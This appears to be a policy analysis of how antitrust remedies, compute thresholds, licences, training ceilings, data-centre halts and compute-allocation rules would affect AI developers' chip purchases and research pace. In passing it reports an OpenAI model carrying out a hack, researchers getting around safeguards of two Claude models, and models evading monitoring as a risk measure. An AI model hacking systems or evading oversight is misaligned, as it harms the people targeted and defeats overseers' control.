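Ending a cloud exclusivity deal would probably let the AI developer bound by it add computing power faster. OpenAI's experience is the best evidence available. Once it was free to buy elsewhere, it added Oracle, Amazon and others while promising to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft. If a competition authority had ended the exclusivity in 2023 to help competing cloud companies, OpenAI would have had more computing power sooner.

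Forcing a cloud company to sell its shares in an AI developer would have a smaller and less predictable effect. The developer would keep the money it had already received, because the buyer of the shares would pay the cloud company. It would lose a likely source of future funding, which would hurt some developers much more than others. Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI is more than OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026, while the $20 billion that Amazon may still invest in Anthropic is small next to the more than $100 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale.

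Cancelling a purchase commitment is the one remedy that would let a developer spend less. Anthropic could then reduce its orders if customers left or its directors wanted to slow down. But it currently wants more compute than it can get, so it would probably sign a new contract immediately, perhaps at a higher price and with a worse place in the queue.

Of these remedies, equal access rules are the most likely to limit an AI company's computing power. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips to rent this year and has promised 70,000 of them to its AI partner. If a regulator made it treat all customers alike and the partner ended up with 50,000, the partner would have 29% less capacity from that supplier. Its rivals would get the other 50,000, so the total would stay the same. People who worry about one company pulling far ahead might welcome this, but it would do little to slow the industry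 as a whole and might even speed it up if the rivals began competing harder.

These remedies all target partnerships, but Alphabet doesn't need a partner because it designs its own chips, owns its own cloud and trains its own models. If authorities broke up the partnerships but left Alphabet intact, they could weaken its main competitors and make it the leader. To treat Alphabet the same way, a court would have to separate Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory, a far more drastic step than the sale of Chrome that Mehta refused to order in the search case.

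Competition law can also hinder efforts to slow AI development. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to buy fewer chips or train smaller models, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act usually forbids. The developers could argue that the agreement was about safety, but judges have generally rejected the argument that competition itself is too dangerous for the public. Anthropic seems willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, so it would want Congress to require the limits or exempt the agreement from antitrust law.

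## Limits on the amount of compute: thresholds, licences, ceilings and building halts

A government can regulate compute directly instead of working through a developer's profits, investors or suppliers. Existing laws of this kind mostly require developers to report on and test their largest models. Some politicians and researchers want governments to go further and require permission to train or sell a model, forbid training runs above a certain size, or stop companies from building data centres.

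### Thresholds that trigger reports and tests

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Legislators usually state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the main American ones are ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
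| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; larger firms also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
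| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | Tell the Commerce Department about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these thresholds caps the compute a developer may use. A developer that crosses one can go on to train a model a hundred times larger, as long as it meets the same duties. The scholars who favour thresholds want them to work this way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes that developers notify regulators and evaluate their models, and that the results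 help decide which precautions to take.

The case for thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities or small companies.

The European Commission's one stronger power is to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

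If a legislature turned the 10^26 FLOP threshold into a ceiling on the size of each training run, the ceiling would not limit most of a developer's compute, which goes to serving customers, running experiments and training other models. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Those figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Anthropic spent seventy times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

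### Most new Claude models are below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include some models that set new performance records. The total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

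How this affects a 10^26 threshold depends on whether a duty applies to a company or to a model. Under SB 53, a single run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is still covered. But the law requires a report only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could have released most of this year's models without one. A competitor that matched Anthropic's methods but never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law. The EU's lower threshold would cover many more of these models.

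The cause is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order, would have needed about 6 × 10^24 three years later. To keep covering equally capable models, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold below even the EU's.

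Regulators are under pressure to raise compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce their workload but also exempt models at least as capable as the ones that first worried them.

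A better solution is probably to keep the compute threshold low and use a company's size to exempt small developers. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

There is also no standard way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Training after pretraining can add a lot of ability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A law that counted only pretraining would have left out whatever compute produced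 those gains.

Anthropic would rather base limits on several measures than on one. It suggests looking at what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI systems is done by AI. These measures are more closely related to the dangers people fear, but they are harder to assess before a developer has paid to train the model.

### Licences and powers to block a model

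Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable systems, with the power to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

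Supporters of licensing argue that some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or if thieves copy it, a fine afterwards won't help much, so an official should look at the evidence first. Opponents doubt that officials can judge models well or quickly. They also worry that a licence would protect large developers, which can afford the lawyers and the tests, from smaller competitors.

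The Trump administration rejected mandatory licensing but seems to have adopted something close to it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in June set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out mandatory licences before release. That same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the approach as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

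An export licence can reduce a developer's foreign sales, but it does not limit how many chips the developer buys. Most proposals to block models would not limit chip purchases either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for a law that would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and for safeguards against misuse of that power. The summary of the proposal does not mention limits on buying chips.

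The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further than Anthropic's June proposal in one respect, because it also covers development and internal use. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three groups:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or have started to. They must publish a report on each such model and report critical safety incidents.
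- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They must also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess their precautions.

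The spending test ignores accounting treatment, so it avoids the problem with profit-based limits. The hypothetical firm that buys its chips and the otherwise identical firm that rents them would both be in the top group.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

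Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical buyer's $140 billion yearly revenue comes from one model, and the Secretary suspends that model for 90 days. The buyer would lose about $7 billion, assuming that customers don't switch to its older models and its other costs stay the same. That is 7% of its chip budget, and it could borrow the money. Meanwhile, it could use the idle chips to serve other models or train a different one.

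A refusal that lasted years would have a larger effect, especially if competitors kept releasing better models. The developer would lose customers and investors, and would probably buy fewer chips. If the government refused permission to every developer that reached the same level of capability, none would lose customers to the others, and the whole industry might keep expanding to sell its existing models.

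The main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is that officials must first know about the danger. Only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, probably about five companies, would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. For other developers, the government would depend on incident reports and anything else it learned. The bill's compute threshold would also need to be lowered if algorithms keep improving, but the bill only lets officials raise it.

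Congress has been slow to act on any of this. A hack by an OpenAI model prompted House members to propose letting the government shut down risky models, according to a July report (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that there was little consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

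In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require the usual tests and audits, and also limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Ceilings on training and operation

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes two compute ceilings: 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence until people can show that it is safe.

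In Aguirre's example, the US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the ceiling. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Any tightly connected group of chips capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip manufacturing would then set up an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, or raise it if safety research made that advisable.

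At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days and cost $1.4 billion. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that compute. But Nesov guesses that a training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the ceiling would start limiting training runs almost immediately.

The ceiling might not limit capability for long. Anthropic could cut such a run by a third to stay under it, then make up the loss with better algorithms. Nesov thinks that methods developed in 2026 may already get about three times as much from each unit of pretraining compute. If algorithms keep doubling the value of compute every nine months, the agency would have to halve the ceiling every nine months to hold capability steady. Governments would have to agree to each reduction just after their companies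 had found a way to comply with the last one.

Aguirre's accounting rules close some loopholes. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training compute counts too. But discarded trial models don't count, so a developer could run unlimited experiments and stay under the ceiling. OpenAI already spends more on research than on serving customers, and a developer with income to reinvest could keep buying research chips and use them to find better algorithms.

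Aguirre's ceiling on operating speed counts only the computations that could affect a given output. A large modern data centre can perform well over 10^20 operations a second, but two customers' conversations normally don't affect each other, so a strict reading of his definition would let a developer serve any number of customers. The ceiling would mainly restrict large groups of AI agents that work together and use each other's results. That includes the kind of automated AI research that worries people most, so the ceiling could be useful even if it didn't limit chip purchases.

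In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a draft treaty with a much lower ceiling. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. Countries would have to put any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. This is the most direct answer to the problem of algorithmic progress, but it would give governments considerable power over what scientists may study.

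This treaty would end the training of new frontier models as the industry now does it. Companies could still serve customers with existing models, and might want more chips for that, but the main reason to expect much higher revenue would be gone. Of all the proposals, this one would most clearly constrain every leading developer from its first day, and governments seem least likely to accept it.

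A ceiling is easier to enforce when dangerous models need a lot of compute, and Kaplan's figure suggests that enforcement will be harder. backslashN worries that it weakens proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Under Aguirre's plan, a group of chips just small enough to avoid the remote controller would take about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP and about 290 days to perform 10^25. If better algorithms allowed developers to build dangerous models with 10^25 FLOP, someone could train one in secret within a year. Nesov is less pessimistic, arguing that the effect on enforcement depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

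Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Supporters of ceilings reply that China might also prefer a limit to an unrestrained race. But Amodei's objection is strongest against a ceiling that the United States adopts alone, and Aguirre's example begins with one.

### Limits on where compute goes, and on one firm's share

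The US government came close to enforcing a limit on companies' data centres in 2025. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule that January, a week before leaving office, mainly to keep advanced chips and models away from China and most of the world's compute in the United States and allied countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

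American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could have put no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The rule would also have limited the total number of advanced chips that many countries could import.

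A company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in a country such as the United Arab Emirates. To put 140,000 there, it would have needed two million worldwide. The percentages did not limit a company's total, and they gave a company that wanted to expand abroad a reason to buy more chips for use at home. The rule could have slowed a company that couldn't find enough power or land in the United States, but that was not its purpose.

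Supporters thought the rule would stop foreign governments from using cheap energy and subsidies to attract the most important data centres. Chip and cloud companies argued that it would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration agreed with the critics and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

Capping the share of the world's AI compute that one company may use would restrain the leader more directly. The EU AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, Aguirre's plan and the Diffusion Rule contain no such cap. They apply to individual models, groups of chips, countries or the location of a company's own compute.

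A share cap would suit people who fear that one company could become too powerful, because it would restrict the leader without stopping the rest of the industry. The cap would have to be quite low to restrict anyone now. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are rising, because they have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

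Suppose a company could use no more than 20% of the world's AI chips. If the world had 20 million chips, the company could use four million, and if the total doubled, it could use eight million. A leading company at the cap could therefore grow its compute only as fast as the industry did. It might even help other companies build data centres to raise its own allowance.

Regulators would also have to decide whether rented chips count towards the owner's cap, the renter's, or both. If Anthropic rents chips from Google, counting them only as Google's would let Anthropic avoid the cap, and counting them only as Anthropic's would let Google own an unlimited number to rent out. Counting them for both would be stricter, but could discourage cloud companies from renting chips to smaller developers.

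### Halts on building data centres

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt construction of new AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment from AI. To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing equipment to countries without similar laws.

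The best argument for the bill is that it would give developers a strong reason to accept a compromise on safeguards. At present, they can keep building while Congress argues. Under a moratorium, they could not build again until Congress acted. The usual objection is that the United States would lose jobs, investment and its lead over China. Developers could also block the compromise if they thought the next Congress would repeal the moratorium.

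A national halt on building data centres would eventually limit companies' computing power, because chips need buildings and power, but it would limit the leading developer more slowly than everyone else. Leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a rich one could rent chips that banks, universities and smaller AI companies now use. A developer with a tenth of the world's compute could quadruple its supply and still use less than half of the total. Companies could also replace old chips in existing data centres with more efficient ones, unless the law covered upgrades.

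State and local governments have imposed or considered smaller halts, often because of noise, water use and electricity bills. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to pause large data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has backed a one-year ban on AI construction, according to a video published with Baeza Garcia's article.

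Local halts can solve local problems, but on their own they mostly move construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using so much electricity, and lifted the pause in 2022. Developers built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets. An American developer that can't build in one county has thousands of others to choose from, though finding a new site and connecting it to the grid may delay it by months. Many halts at once could limit total construction if they covered most of the places with spare power.

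### Measures that only make building more expensive

Other politicians want data centres to pay more of the costs they impose. The Ratepayer Protection Act, for example, aims to keep households and small businesses from paying for the power plants and lines that data centres need. The argument for such laws is fairness. The main objection is that it can be hard to tell which customer caused a utility to build something, and that a new power line may benefit everyone.

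These laws allow a developer to build as much as it can pay for, and electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI compute. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $45 billion. If $30 billion of that buys chips that last five years and $15 billion buys buildings and other equipment that last fifteen, the yearly cost is about $7 billion before power. Running it all year on electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour adds about $700 million. If a law raised the price of power by a quarter, the total yearly cost would rise by about 2%.

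Delay would cost much more. If the data centre earned $2 for each dollar of yearly cost, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, opening it a year late would lose about $15 billion of revenue. This helps explain why developers have been willing to pay extra for power. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause, and several large technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House in March. A law that made data centres pay more but connected them to the grid sooner could speed up reinvestment.

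The tax on overseas data centres that President Trump suggested in November 2026 would also raise costs without stopping construction. If a developer rented a fifth of its compute abroad and paid a 10% tax on it, its total compute costs would rise by 2%. The tax might persuade some companies to build in the United States instead, which could benefit American workers and tax revenue. But it could also send more projects to towns that are already trying to keep data centres out.

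## Rules on how a developer uses its compute

A government could also let a developer buy as many chips as it can afford and regulate only how it uses them. Several people proposed such rules in 2026, mostly because they fear that AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI. They want to slow that research. They didn't design the rules to reduce chip purchases, and some want developers to keep earning plenty of money from their existing models.

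### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

An allocation floor is a minimum share of a developer's compute that must go to a stated use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed two such floors for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group forecasts AI progress and worries mainly about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Under its plan, a developer would have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. It could use up to 5% to make its models more capable.

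Without supporting rules, a developer could get around the customer floor by selling access to a friendly company, which would use the model to write training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes barring developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with roughly the same access as employees would check compliance, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

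The safety floor is harder to enforce because many research projects make models both safer and more capable, and the developer knows much more about its projects than any regulator does. The group proposes checking whether the developer publishes the work, rather than whether the work concerns safety. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would then bear the full cost but have to share the results with all its competitors.

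A developer might also keep its best methods out of any experiment it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, for example for code that reveals a model's design. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to improving capabilities. The government would raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

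The same plan includes a temporary pause, which amounts to a customer floor of 100%, so a developer would have to leave idle any chip that wasn't serving customers. The plan also describes a direct limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. In August the group thought this would be the best system if governments could run it well, because it rewards a developer for being safer and not only for being slower. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. By December the group preferred limits on research compute for the time being (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

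To estimate the effect of the two floors, the AI Futures Project assumed that they would start once AI could fully automate software engineering, and that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective share of compute for capabilities research is therefore 10%, compared with 64% in Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted developer.

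The group concluded that the floors would gain a lot of time, but mostly while models were still relatively weak. It would rather gain that time later, when extra months are worth more because the danger is greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. A fixed share probably becomes less effective as AI improves, because each chip then gets more research done. The calculation relies on two group members' median guesses about how AI research speeds up, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular date.

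### Auditing what the chips did

An allocation floor works only if someone can find out how a company used its chips. Larsen and Dean proposed a four-step method for doing this in November 2026.

The developer first keeps a log of all its computing, measured in chip-hours. For each job, the log records details such as who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. For a research job, it must also record the code and data, and for a customer's request, whether the developer will train on it.

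The developer then converts the different types of chip to a common unit and uses both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes generating training data and running AI agents that assist the researchers. Larsen and Dean admit that the definition has many borderline cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as the permitted work can't improve capabilities much.

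Next, the developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It includes an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, the unrestricted developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities, or 66% counting the 2% that serves customers whose conversations feed back into training. Filters against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Under the proposed restrictions, the capabilities total falls to 20%. The AI Futures Project's plan is stricter and leaves 5% for capabilities.

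Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a developer would have a lot to gain from misreporting. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even when a developer has that incentive. If they mean 6% of all compute, a developer that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is tolerable, but one that reported 5% might be using 11%, more than double the permitted amount. Auditors could enforce a loose limit much more reliably than a tight one.

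The penalty for a false report also matters. Larsen and Dean suggest that developers first put these figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel that carries real legal liability. Directors who could be liable for a false figure would probably want their own staff to check it first.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, and expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. The snapshot gives regulators a baseline, but doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular division of its compute.

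### Making a new model wait

Amodei would restrict which models a developer may use for research, not how much compute the research gets. Under his November proposal, a developer would have to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

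The developer could still sell the new model during the wait, so it would lose no revenue, and customers would get the model before the developer's own researchers could use it to speed up their work. The AI Futures Project had suggested a longer version in August, which would let developers use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. It expected this rule to slow progress less than the allocation floors while models were weak, and more once they were strong. It also thought that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

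Two analyses estimate how much Amodei's proposal would delay later milestones. The first two columns of figures below are from Lifland, and the last is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability.

| Wait before a new model may assist research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
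|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The total delay can be longer than the wait because a developer has to wait again for each new generation. It isn't much longer, because researchers keep using the best model available to them, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

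In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed wait wouldn't gain that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since in their results a 60-day wait gains less time per day of waiting than a 14-day wait.

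Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes this promise. He calculates that it would gain only 84 days even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. He thinks Anthropic should adopt longer waits whether or not its competitors do. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but considers 14 days useful practice.

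Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

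Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a six-week delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI but barely affect when somebody builds a dangerous system, since Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic can still take delivery of chips during the delay and use them for customers or experiments.

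### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist would tie the limit to a property of the model, its pretraining loss. This measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it, on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over *N* tokens

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 90% chance would have a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures contain the same information.

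In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at prediction, and he expects more of them when the loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could cross a limit only after reaching a stated milestone, such as finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

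Pachocki didn't name the first limit. Several of his OpenAI colleagues said they weren't making a specific proposal yet, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute ceiling. When a better pretraining method produces the same model from less compute, the developer gains room to train a stronger model under a compute ceiling, but not under a perplexity limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who welcomed the proposal in a personal capacity for roughly this reason.

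Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss for three reasons. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's models show this as clearly as the three versions of Claude Sonnet do on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
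|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended model behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

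Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape such a limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and developers under a limit would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

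Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of the progress in that time came from other kinds of training. A limit on pretraining set in 2023 would have missed that progress. But pretraining improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit could well have more effect now.

Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Davidmanheim points out that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic seem closer to any limit. Measuring loss per word instead of per token should remove most of this difference, though developers would also have to test their models on the same text.

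Pachocki and Kaplan have fairly similar views. Pachocki allowed for other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. Neither proposes limiting how many chips a developer buys.

### More revenue, more chips and a sharper rebound

A customer floor could help a developer buy more chips. Suppose the hypothetical firm with $140 billion of yearly revenue raised the share of its compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. It would then have about 2.7 times as much compute to sell. Even if it had to halve its prices to sell all of it, revenue would rise to $188 billion. With other costs unchanged at $42 billion, it could spend $146 billion on chips instead of $98 billion.

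If the firm had to cut prices by three quarters, its revenue would fall to $94 billion and its chip budget to $52 billion. Anthropic says it has more demand than it can serve, which makes the first outcome plausible for one company. But if every developer moved chips to customers at once, prices would drop much further, and some developers might then buy fewer chips.

The floor also raises the number of chips a developer must buy to expand its research. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a developer could use only one chip in 20 for capabilities research, so it would have to buy 200,000 chips to add 10,000 for that purpose. It would do so if the 140,000 chips that served customers earned enough to pay for the rest.

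As a developer's total compute grows, a fixed share of it allows more research. The table shows a hypothetical developer that starts with one million chips and uses 66% of them to improve capabilities. A rule cuts that share, the developer's stock of chips doubles twice, and the rule then ends.

| Chips working on capabilities | 20% allowed | 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 660,000 | 660,000 |
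| When the rule starts | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| After the stock reaches four million | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| If the rule ends and the share returns to 66% | 2,640,000 | 2,640,000 |

Under the looser rule, the developer ends up with more research chips than it had before the rule began. Its research compute more than triples when that rule ends, and rises thirteenfold when the stricter rule ends. Contracts with customers would probably prevent the developer from moving all the chips to research at once, but it could still move many of them quickly.

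The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" and warns that it could make progress extremely fast if an agreement collapsed. The group worries about this most for international agreements, which could last for years or decades. It expects competition with China to end a purely American slowdown within about a year, which would leave less time for chips to accumulate.

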